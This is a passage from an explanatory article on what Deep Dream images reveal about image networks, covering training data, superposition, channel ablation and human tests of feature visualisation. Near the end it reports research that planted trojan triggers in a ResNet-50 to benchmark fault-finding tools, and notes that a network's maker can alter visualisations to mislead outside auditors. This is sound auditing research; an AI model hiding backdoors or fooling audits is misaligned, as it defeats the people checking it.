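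These experiments are strong evidence that the training data influence what channels respond to, because the design and starting weights stayed the same. Some labels may have changed for other reasons, though, since a channel near the 0.04 threshold can change its label after a small shift in its weights. A useful control would be to count how many labels change when training continues on the original collection. Running Deep Dream on the retrained networks would be another test. If the explanation is right, the images should show fewer dogs and more arches as training on Places proceeds.

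### Merging the labels

Retraining on Places changes both the photographs and the labels, so it can't show which of them matters. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, changed only the labels. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, so they could merge neighbouring classes into the broader class above them. They trained separate AlexNets on the same 1.2 million photographs with 918, 753, 486, 127, 79 and 9 classes, and tested how well each network's features worked on other tasks after further training.

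| Labels in the first round of training | Object detection score | Scene classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2% |
| 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| None (random weights) | 41.3 | 35.7% |

A network trained on 127 broad classes, about an eighth of the original number, kept most of the benefit of training and much of the ability to make fine distinctions that its labels did not require. Huh and colleagues tested this ability by finding each photograph's nearest neighbour, the photograph with the most similar activations, and checking whether the two belonged to the same original class. The network trained on broad classes did only about 15% worse than one trained on the original classes.

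This is some evidence that breed labels aren't essential for dogs to appear in Deep Dream images. A network that only has to recognise dogs may still learn features that separate a schnauzer from a spaniel, because the photographs contain those features. The evidence is indirect, since Huh and colleagues measured task performance, not what the channels respond to or what Deep Dream produces.

Merging classes has limits. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reduces ImageNet to 11 classes, one of which, "dog", covers all 118 breeds. Features learned from these labels alone were worse at finding photographs of the same original class than features learned by treating each photograph as its own class. Combining the two kinds of training raised the share of correct first matches from 42.8% to 51.4%. Broad labels seem to help with fine distinctions, but these 11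 are not enough by themselves.

Another result from Huh and colleagues supports the idea that shared parts matter. They tested how well networks trained on fine classes had also learned the broader classes containing them. The networks had learned broad classes whose members look alike, such as mammals, better than those whose members look different, such as home appliances. Hertzmann's suggestion about birds and umbrellas predicts the same contrast.

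They also varied the number of photographs while keeping all 1,000 classes. Halving the photographs per class lowered the detection score from 58.3 to 57.0, and halving them again lowered it to 54.6. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that studies using subsets of ImageNet reached conflicting conclusions about whether classes or photographs matter more.

All of these experiments changed many classes at once. To explain the dogs, one would change only the dog classes:

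| Training set | Dog photographs | Dog labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12% | 118 |
| Breeds merged | 12% | 1 |
| Nine in ten dog photographs removed | about 1.3% | 118 |

If the dogs in dreams come from the number of dog photographs, they should remain after the merger and largely disappear when most of the photographs are removed. If they come from the need to tell breeds apart, they should become rarer after the merger, and some should remain after the removal. If both changes reduce them, both causes contribute.

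Huh and colleagues removed the 229 ImageNet classes that overlap with PASCAL, an object-detection dataset whose 20 classes include dogs and birds, and trained a network on the other 771. It detected PASCAL's objects nearly as well as a network trained on all 1,000 classes. Running Deep Dream on a network like this would be a useful extreme test, showing what appears in the sky when the training classes include no dogs.

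The matching test for arches needs photographs that are each labelled with both the scene and the objects in it. The ADE collection, part of Broden, has both kinds of label, but Broden contains only 38 photographs per scene label on average, far too few to train a network from scratch.

### Are these channels detectors at all?

Gale and colleagues argue that the channels in such counts shouldn't be called object detectors. They examined an AlexNet unit that responds to monarch butterflies and sits just above the convolutional layers. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, so it easily passes the 75% rule. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs that the network classified correctly, and another 72 of the 1,241 didn't activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, the unit responds to more of them, but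 over 99% of the photographs above that threshold show something else.

The figure of 99% makes the unit look worse than it is, because only about 1 in 580 photographs in the test shows a monarch. If a unit responded to every monarch and to 1% of the other 720,295 photographs, 85% of its responses would still be wrong. The 5% doesn't count against the unit either, since 60 photographs can't include more than about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs. The 72 monarchs with an activation of zero are stronger evidence against it, because no threshold would let the unit pick them out.

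Their results for GoogLeNet's bus channels were also mixed. In a test with 300 buses among 100,000 photographs, the best channel of the ImageNet version had 58 buses among its 100 strongest responses, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. Yet the channel that overlapped most with buses in Network Dissection had no buses among its 100 strongest responses. It may respond to something that buses share with other vehicles, in which case "bus" is the wrong label.

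Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a question of terminology, and that these units respond to features more common in some classes than in others. The training-data explanation requires only that weaker claim. A channel for fur that responds to dogs, bears and rugs can still help fill a dream with dogs if other channels respond to snouts and ears. The objection applies more strongly to counting "dog channels" as if each were separate evidence about dogs.

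Deep Dream depends on channels sometimes responding to images that don't contain what they detect. A channel that responded only to real dogs would have zero activation on a photograph of clouds, so Deep Dream couldn't use it to start turning a cloud into a dog.

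## What a dream says about a network's priorities

It is tempting to look at a sky full of dogs and conclude that dogs are a high priority for the network. "Priority" could mean at least four different things here, and a dream is direct evidence for only one of them:

| Kind of priority | What it would mean for dogs | What a dream shows |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Dog patterns raise the layer's activations more than other patterns do | This, for the starting images used |
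| Capacity | Dog features take up much of the layer's limited room | That the layer has such features, but not how much room they take up |
| Influence | Dog features change the network's answers a good deal | Nothing directly |
| Reward | Dog features lowered the error a good deal during training | Nothing directly |

A dream can't show influence directly because Deep Dream's calculation stops at the chosen layer and never uses the weights above it. If someone replaced all the weights in the four blocks above the default layer, and in the final classifier, with random numbers, the network would be useless for classifying photographs but would still produce exactly the same dreams, given the same random shifts.

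Inferring from a dream which features influence the network's output, or which ones training rewarded, requires assuming that training doesn't leave a layer with strong responses that the rest of the network hardly uses.

### A strong response with little effect on the answer

The linear example with two patterns shows what happens when this assumption fails. The layer has gains of 3 and 2 for the two patterns, and the image contains amounts *u* and *v* of them. Now add a class score that gives the first channel a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 1:

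$$S = 0.01\,a_1 + a_2 = 0.03u + 2v$$

Ten steps of Deep Dream from equal parts have these effects:

| | High-gain pattern | Low-gain pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution to the score at the start | 0.03 | 2 |
| Amount after ten steps | 613 | 29 |
| Contribution to the score after ten steps | 18 | 58 |

The high-gain pattern fills the dream, but setting its channel to zero in the starting image would lower the score only from 2.03 to 2. The finished dream contains 21 times as much of this pattern as the starting image, yet the other pattern still accounts for three quarters of the score.

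In general, setting channel *i* to zero lowers the score by roughly

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}$$

Deep Dream uses the activation *a<sub>i</sub>* and leaves out the derivative, whereas maximising the class score back-propagates the derivatives regardless of the activations. In the example, ten steps of plain gradient ascent on *S* would take the high-gain pattern from 1 to 1.03 and the low-gain pattern from 1 to 3.

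Two networks can give every photograph identical scores yet produce dreams dominated by different patterns. Multiplying a channel's activations by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves every score unchanged, but it can change which pattern dominates the dream.

Training makes such extreme cases less likely, because many training programs penalise the sum of the squared weights. A gain of 3 with a weight of 0.01 adds about 9 to that sum, while two weights of 0.17 have nearly the same product and add only 0.06. Milder imbalances could easily persist, though. Back-propagation also multiplies a channel's training signal by its weights in the next layer, so a channel that the next layer barely uses gets little training. Its strong response may be left over from the random starting weights.

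A large weight doesn't guarantee influence either. If a channel adds 5 to the score of every class, the probabilities don't change.

### How training divides a layer's room

The theory that links reward to capacity comes from toy networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data in which they knew all the features, meaning the properties of the input that a network might represent. Each feature had an importance, which is how heavily an error on it counted in the loss. As an illustration, which they did not measure, they suggest that a floppy ear feature might be very important to an ImageNet network because telling dogs apart is such a large part of the task.

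The toy network squeezes a list of features *x* into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80% of the inputs, it kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition causes interference, in which a feature that is present also makes its neighbours look slightly present.

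One can work out the trade-off by hand for two features and a single dimension, a case that Elhage and colleagues also study. Suppose that each feature occurs with probability *p* and then takes a random value between 0 and 1, and that the first has importance 1 and the second importance *V*. The network can ignore the second feature and guess its average, or give the two features opposite signs in the same dimension. The expected losses are

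$$\text{ignore:}\;\; V\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{share:}\;\; (1+V)\,\frac{p^2}{6}$$

Sharing causes errors only when both features occur at once, so its cost falls with the square of *p*. The network can also drop the first feature and give the second the whole dimension. The best choice depends on *V*:

| How often each feature occurs | Ignore the second feature | Share the dimension | Drop the first feature |
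|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *V* below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 10% | *V* below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |
| 1% | *V* below 0.005 | 0.005 to 197.5 | above 197.5 |

If both features occur in more than 57% of inputs, sharing is never the best choice. Which features a network represents therefore depends on their importance, and when features are rare, it can represent less important ones too.

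Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned "room" into a number. If *W<sub>i</sub>* is the list of weights with which feature *i* enters the layer, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity equals 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, ½ if it is one of an opposite pair of equal length, and ⅖ if it is one of five features arranged as a regular pentagon. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

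At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension with others. A feature gets a full dimension if even the last bit of that capacity lowers the loss by more than this amount, and nothing if even the first bit would lower it by less. Scherlis and colleagues calculated how capacity is divided in a toy network that computes a weighted sum of squares. The amount of sharing depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. With a kurtosis of 11, a feature gets nothing if its importance is below a fifth of a cut-off, half a dimension at three fifths of it, and a full dimension above it. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, no features share.

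If dogs take up extra capacity in GoogLeNet, that capacity should be spread over more dog features, such as separate ones for ears, muzzles and kinds of coat, because no single feature can have a capacity above 1. Zhou and colleagues found 15 dog channels in AlexNet, as well as extra channels for dogs' legs and other parts, which fits this. But the theory can't be used to predict exactly what happens with photographs, because the toy model's features occur independently, whereas ears and muzzles usually appear together.

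Capacity also differs from what a dream measures, which is how strongly a layer responds along a direction. Capacity depends on how free that direction is of other features. In the linear example, the two patterns have separate channels, so each has a capacity of 1, yet one leads the dream by 21 to 1. The dog texture, with eight identical channels, and the teapot, with a single channel, also have a capacity of 1 each, because eight copies of a channel still cover only one direction.

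A dream still gives some evidence about capacity. If a layer gives a feature no capacity, changing that feature doesn't change the layer's activations, so the gradient doesn't push the image towards it. A pattern that repeatedly emerges from noise is therefore probably one that the layer represents. A missing pattern is much weaker evidence that the layer doesn't represent it, because a stronger pattern may have crowded it out or a ReLU may have blocked its gradient.

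Later work has weakened the case that a network gives more capacity to the features that training rewards most. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights alone can make features share neurons, even when there are more neurons than features. A shared channel therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training gave its features low priority. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Adler and Shavit showing that, for a broad class of tasks, computing *m* outputs with features that share neurons takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons. Merely storing the features takes far fewer. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues mainly stores and recovers features, so a working layer may support less sharing than that network does.

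### Whether single channels are the right thing to read

A dream doesn't depend on whether features line up with channels, since rotating the layer's activations leaves the dream unchanged. But this alignment matters when someone then lists the channels that grew. If unrelated features share channels, the list is a poor guide to which features grew.

Researchers call a channel that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible reason. Features could also be perpendicular to each other but not line up with the channels.

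*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argued that superposition was "the wrong explanation for InceptionV1", the network on which Deep Dream was first shown. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce the evidence for that explanation. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog channels, and they took it to be stored there in superposition. Cammarata now writes that no later channel reads that combination, so nothing was stored in it.

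Cammarata blames the confusion on weak tools and on faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. Almost none of the channels in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader channels, such as one for cars in general where the large ones had several for particular kinds of car. These broader channels still didn't mix unrelated things.

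The essay offers a working hypothesis, and how many channels count as interpretable depends on who is judging, as the dispute over object detectors shows. If the hypothesis holds up, it gives a better way to judge a layer's capacity than a dream does. A layer with little capacity for dogs would have one or two channels for dogs in general, while a layer with more would have channels for particular kinds of dog.

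Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into features.

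Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". A list of what excites this neuron would not show this connection. A dream has the same limitation, because it too shows only what excites a layer.

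Some evidence also suggests that strong responses tend to be influential. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons in a language model's "experts", the parts that the model switches on selectively. Setting the weakest 92.2% of their activations to zero on each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The 92.2% figure is not typical of other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of its neurons each of 23 models must keep to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% (about 14,000 neurons) and the largest 21.5% (about 286,000). Both studies measured activations on ordinary text, so neither shows that activations are equally influential when an optimiser has pushed them far above their usual values, as Deep Dream does.

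The dispute isn't over. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, still starts from the view that neurons are polysemantic because models use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output) but not in the neurons themselves.

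### The arm attached to the dumbbell

Mordvintsev and colleagues, who published Deep Dream, found one clear case of influence, the arm in their pictures of dumbbells, but they found it by maximising a class score, not a whole layer's activation. Every dumbbell picture they printed includes an arm, and they suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

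Every path from a pixel to a class score runs through the weights above the middle layers. If arms keep appearing when the program raises the "dumbbell" score, arm-like pixels probably raise that score. The picture is therefore evidence that arms influence the score, and it also hints at what training rewarded. If nearly all the training photographs of dumbbells include an arm, a network that uses the arm to identify dumbbells makes fewer errors on them. The association becomes a fault only when an image shows a dumbbell on a rack, or an arm holding something else.

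A whole-layer dream from the same network could also have contained arms and dumbbells, perhaps joined together. But the network uses a middle layer's channels for all its classes, so a channel that detects arms might help it recognise baseball players as much as dumbbells. The weights that make an arm count towards "dumbbell" are in later layers, which Deep Dream doesn't use when it maximises a middle layer.

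The dumbbell pictures don't show how much the arm matters. The optimiser can change the whole image, so it will add anything that raises the score even slightly, unless that displaces something that would raise it more. One could test the arm's importance by covering it in real photographs of dumbbells and comparing the drop in score with the drop from covering an equally large piece of the background. The 2015 post doesn't report such a test.

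### Removing channels and counting the errors

A more general test of influence is to switch channels off and see which answers get worse. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the 365-class version of Places. They removed channels from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, by setting each removed channel's output to zero everywhere, without changing or retraining the rest of the network.

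For each type of scene, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They first removed each channel separately and ranked the channels by how much accuracy fell on the training photographs. Then they removed whole groups of channels and measured the effect on photographs the network had not been trained on. The separate photographs matter because a channel could rank highly on the training photographs by luck.

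The four most important channels for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing groups of channels had these effects:

| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

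Four channels, fewer than 1% of the layer, account for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts, and 20 account for nearly 90% of it. The test set has only 100 photographs of each scene type, so the figures for one class could be off by a few points, but the drops in accuracy are far larger than that. The pattern also holds on average over all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

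Removing 20 channels almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. A channel's influence therefore has to be judged by its effect on particular answers. A dream seems to offer a single ranking of the network's priorities, which would hide these differences. Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that best matched nameable concepts tended to be important to many classes, which fits the idea that training favours parts that many classes share.

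They also checked the result by making tiny changes to photographs that caused the network to give a wrong answer. When such a change made the network label a ski resort a "bedroom", its responses to snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, and its channels for beds, heads and sofas became more active, although the photograph looked the same. Across more than 1,000 altered photographs, the channels that changed most were those the removal test had shown to be important for the right answer or the wrong one.

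The same test could show whether the channels that produce the dogs in a dream affect how the network classifies images. A researcher would run Deep Dream on GoogLeNet from many noise images, find the 20 channels whose share of the sum of squares grew most, and set them to zero while the network classifies ordinary photographs. As a control, the researcher would remove random sets of 20 channels with similar average activations. The channels need to be removed as a group because, if eight of them respond to much the same dog texture, the other seven can compensate when any one is removed, and each would look unimportant.

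Because a dream isn't tied to single channels, removing a direction would be a closer match. Let *d* be the average change in the layer's channel activations between the noise images and the finished dreams, scaled to length 1. At every position, one replaces the activations *a* with

$$a - (a\cdot d)\,d$$

which deletes whatever the layer has along that direction and leaves the rest alone. If accuracy on dogs then falls much further than it does for random directions that carry as much activation, the dog patterns have influence as well as a strong response. If it hardly falls, the layer resembles the example with the weight of 0.01. The researcher should also check separately whether the network still recognises a dog and whether it still gets the breed right, since without its fur patterns it might take a Norwich terrier for some other small dog but not for a teapot.

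## How far the images can be trusted

Using finished dreams to decide which channels to remove makes sense only if the dreams are a reasonably accurate guide to what the layer responds to. Most of the evidence on this is about images made for a single channel or class. These are easier to test, because researchers can check whether someone who has studied a channel's image correctly predicts which photographs the channel responds to strongly.

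The main worries also apply to whole layers, because Deep Dream uses the same gradient ascent and also drives activations far above their starting values. The exact figures don't apply, because a dream that starts from a photograph and stops after 40 steps probably stays closer to a real picture than a channel image grown from noise over thousands of steps. But a dream mixes the responses of hundreds of channels, so there is no single thing a viewer should recognise, which makes mistakes harder to notice.

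### Different routes through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether GoogLeNet processes an optimised image of a class in the same way as photographs of that class. If an optimised image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers leading to the "cat" score.

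They picked 10 ImageNet classes at random and made 10 images for each by maximising the class score. Comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two images, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the activations from smallest to largest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Let *r*<sub>same</sub> be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, *r*<sub>diff</sub> the average between photographs of different classes, and *r*<sub>opt</sub> the average between a photograph and an optimised image of its class. The result for a layer is then

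$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and a value of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other things are.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, *s* was close to 0, which means the activations for an optimised cat were about as similar to those for a real cat as the activations for a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Deep Dream's default layer is a little past the middle of GoogLeNet, where the similarity was still low. However, an image optimised for that layer might have a higher similarity there than one optimised for a class score.

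Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by optimised images being unfamiliar to the network. They replaced the photographs in the two baselines with less familiar ones, including some from NINCO, a collection whose objects belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still produced more similar activations than an optimised image and an ordinary photograph of its class did. Unfamiliar content alone therefore doesn't explain the result, unless optimised images are much stranger to the network than NINCO's photographs.

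Part of the gap may come from where things appear in the picture. The correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 of them (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions). ImageNet photographs usually have one object in the middle, while optimised images tend to scatter fragments everywhere. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much position matters.

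A high value of *s* wouldn't prove that an image is reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

The same test would work for Deep Dream. A researcher would make dreams from noise, pick out the ones in which labellers see dogs, and compare the activations these dreams produce with those produced by photographs of dogs and of other things. The dreams should start from noise because a dream that starts from a photograph shares some of that photograph's activations.

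### What a peak leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what activation maximisation can guarantee. At best, the method finds the input that activates a unit most and, when run in reverse, the input that activates it least. Their theorem is about using those two inputs and their activations to predict the unit's activation for some other input.

An image with a single pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let its grey level run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and take two units that both have their lowest activation at black and their highest at white:

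| Grey level | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activation maximisation produces the same white picture for units A and B, but A responds to almost anything that isn't black, while B responds only to something very close to white. Someone who has seen only the white picture and the black one can't tell which unit they belong to. The safest prediction for the unit's response to a mid-grey pixel is 0.5, which is wrong by about half the range for either unit.

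According to the theorem, no method of estimating an activation from the two extreme images can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. This holds even if one knows that the function is a neural network, or that it never falls as its inputs rise. No method can even guarantee to tell correctly whether the activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

If a unit's activation is a linear function of its input, its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them are enough to work out the function for one pixel, but not for two. For example, with black as 0 and white as 1, the functions 0.9*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1 and 0.1*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ + 0.9 both peak at 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and both fall to 0 when the first is black and the second white. But when both pixels are white, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The same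 ambiguity arises with GoogLeNet's input, which has 150,528 numbers.

It helps to know that the activation can't change quickly. If it could change by at most 0.12 for each 0.1 of grey, a grey level of 0.8 would have to give at least 0.76. For a real network, we seldom know a limit tight enough to be useful.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often training produces units that mislead in this way, so optimised images may still be informative about many real units. The result also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since they too come only from the top of its activation range.

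Deep Dream normally stops before it reaches a peak, so the theorem doesn't describe it exactly. A record of the objective at every step can provide information that the peak alone doesn't. For example, if the starting image were mid-grey, unit A would already be near its maximum, while unit B would be far below its own. But the record covers only the images along one path.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods. By that standard, a Deep Dream image with a sky full of dogs would be a good reason to look for channels that respond to dogs, but it wouldn't confirm anything about them. They also showed that a network's maker can alter what optimised images show while leaving the network's behaviour on photographs essentially unchanged, so outsiders shouldn't rely on such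 images to audit a network.

### What people can predict from the images

Experiments on people give a better idea of how informative the images usually are. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in a laboratory for single channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that activate a channel strongly, usually alongside others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or images optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

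| Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (23 other people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong (the same 23 people) | 65% | 73% |

People did little better than guessing without reference images, so the optimised images helped. Photographs helped more, and in the first experiment people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that *Feature Visualization* had selected as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

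The test favours photographs in one respect, because participants also had to choose between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network responds to natural images, which is a fair reply for GoogLeNet. They also made the task as easy as they could by choosing pairs from the two extremes of a channel's activation.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes a larger experiment, which collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers on 767 units from nine networks. For every network, photographs helped the workers more than optimised images did, with about 80% of their answers correct when they saw photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

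They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50, by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. These still activate a unit more than almost all other photographs do, but accuracy fell close to chance with optimised images and also fell sharply with photographs. Seeing what excites a unit most therefore helps little in predicting its more ordinary responses. This is a problem for interpreting Deep Dream images, since a photograph of clouds presumably excites most dog channels only weakly.

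Geirhos and colleagues used people's responses for 84 GoogLeNet units to look for something that predicts how easy a unit's image is to read. People were more accurate on units for which the gradient changed direction less over the first steps of the ascent (rank correlation −0.36). A measure based on the whole path showed no relation to accuracy (0.02), so the finding is only tentative. These early changes in direction would be easy to record during a Deep Dream run.

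### Causes and correlates

Optimised images can still be useful even if photographs are more helpful. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so the photographs that activate a channel most may not show whether it responds to the eyes or the face. If only the eyes raise the activation, gradient ascent does not favour adding a face.

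Olah and his co-authors recognise that a single optimised image can still mislead by showing only one of the things that excite a channel. They therefore optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image *m*, they compute a table of how strongly each pair of channels *c* and *d* is active at the same positions *p*, and then compare the tables of different images:

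$$G^{(m)}_{cd} = \sum_p a^{(m)}_{pc}\,a^{(m)}_{pd}, \qquad C = -\sum_m \sum_{n\neq m} \cos\big(G^{(m)}, G^{(n)}\big)$$

The program maximises *C* together with the channel's activation. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional, so images that activate the same combinations of channels lower the total. *G* adds up all positions, so moving a dog from left to right hardly changes it, and the images have to differ in content or texture.

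For one GoogLeNet channel, a single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all of them had fur. Olah and his co-authors concluded that the channel responds mainly to fur texture. They checked this against real photographs, and one that activated the channel showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

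This is a good example of how to use optimised images, since the photographs could have contradicted the conclusion. However, *Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes. Anyone who adds this term to the layer objective should therefore be careful about treating eyes in the resulting images as evidence of what the layer detects.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes directly. They took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more, which should be easy for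 someone who knows what causes the response.

Each square had the average colour of the pixels it hid, so its colour didn't help participants choose. The test involved 323 online workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. They chose correctly about 67% of the time with optimised images, 66 to 67% with photographs or a mixture of both, and 60% without any reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would be correct 63% of the time. The researchers who designed the test did only slightly better than the online workers.

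The optimised images in this test were already varied, nine for each channel, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the result. However, a square is too crude to separate an eye from the fur around it. The test also measures what people take from the images, not whether the images contain the right causes. Each step of gradient ascent adds something that raises the activation, but the network may reach the same activation by a different route in a photograph, as the results of Geirhos and colleagues suggest. If so, the cause in the optimised image isn't the cause in the photograph.

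### Finding planted faults

Optimisation has a clearer advantage when the available photographs don't contain what causes a network's error. If a network misreads pictures of a rare object, searching a collection that lacks that object won't reveal the fault. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by planting 12 faults (trojans) in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a picture contains a certain trigger.

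| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | An elephant-skin texture leads to "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| An object that is naturally in the picture | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

Casper and colleagues knew every trigger, so they could check whether an image helped people find the right one. They compared seven existing methods that create images from scratch. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two of these maximised the score of the wrong class, and the other two maximised the activation of the ten units in the layer just before it that raised that score most. Each pair used two different ways of representing the image. They made 100 images with each method and kept the 10 that best met its objective.

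The best method on average uses an image generator to design patches that still cause the wrong answer when the patch or its surroundings change. It is not a form of feature visualisation. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that combining methods worked better than using any single one, and that the style triggers were the hardest to find. The competition led to a new record on the benchmark, but *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still challenging.

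The benchmark doesn't include Deep Dream, which would probably do worse than the four versions of feature visualisation it tested. Those all started from the class with the fault, much as Google's engineers started from "dumbbell" when they found the arm, while a whole-layer dream doesn't start from any class. The triggers were also rare in training, with a patch or style in one of every 3,000 images, while dogs appear in about one of every nine. The absence of a smiley emoji from a dream is therefore very little evidence that the network lacks that fault.

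### Newer methods and their scores

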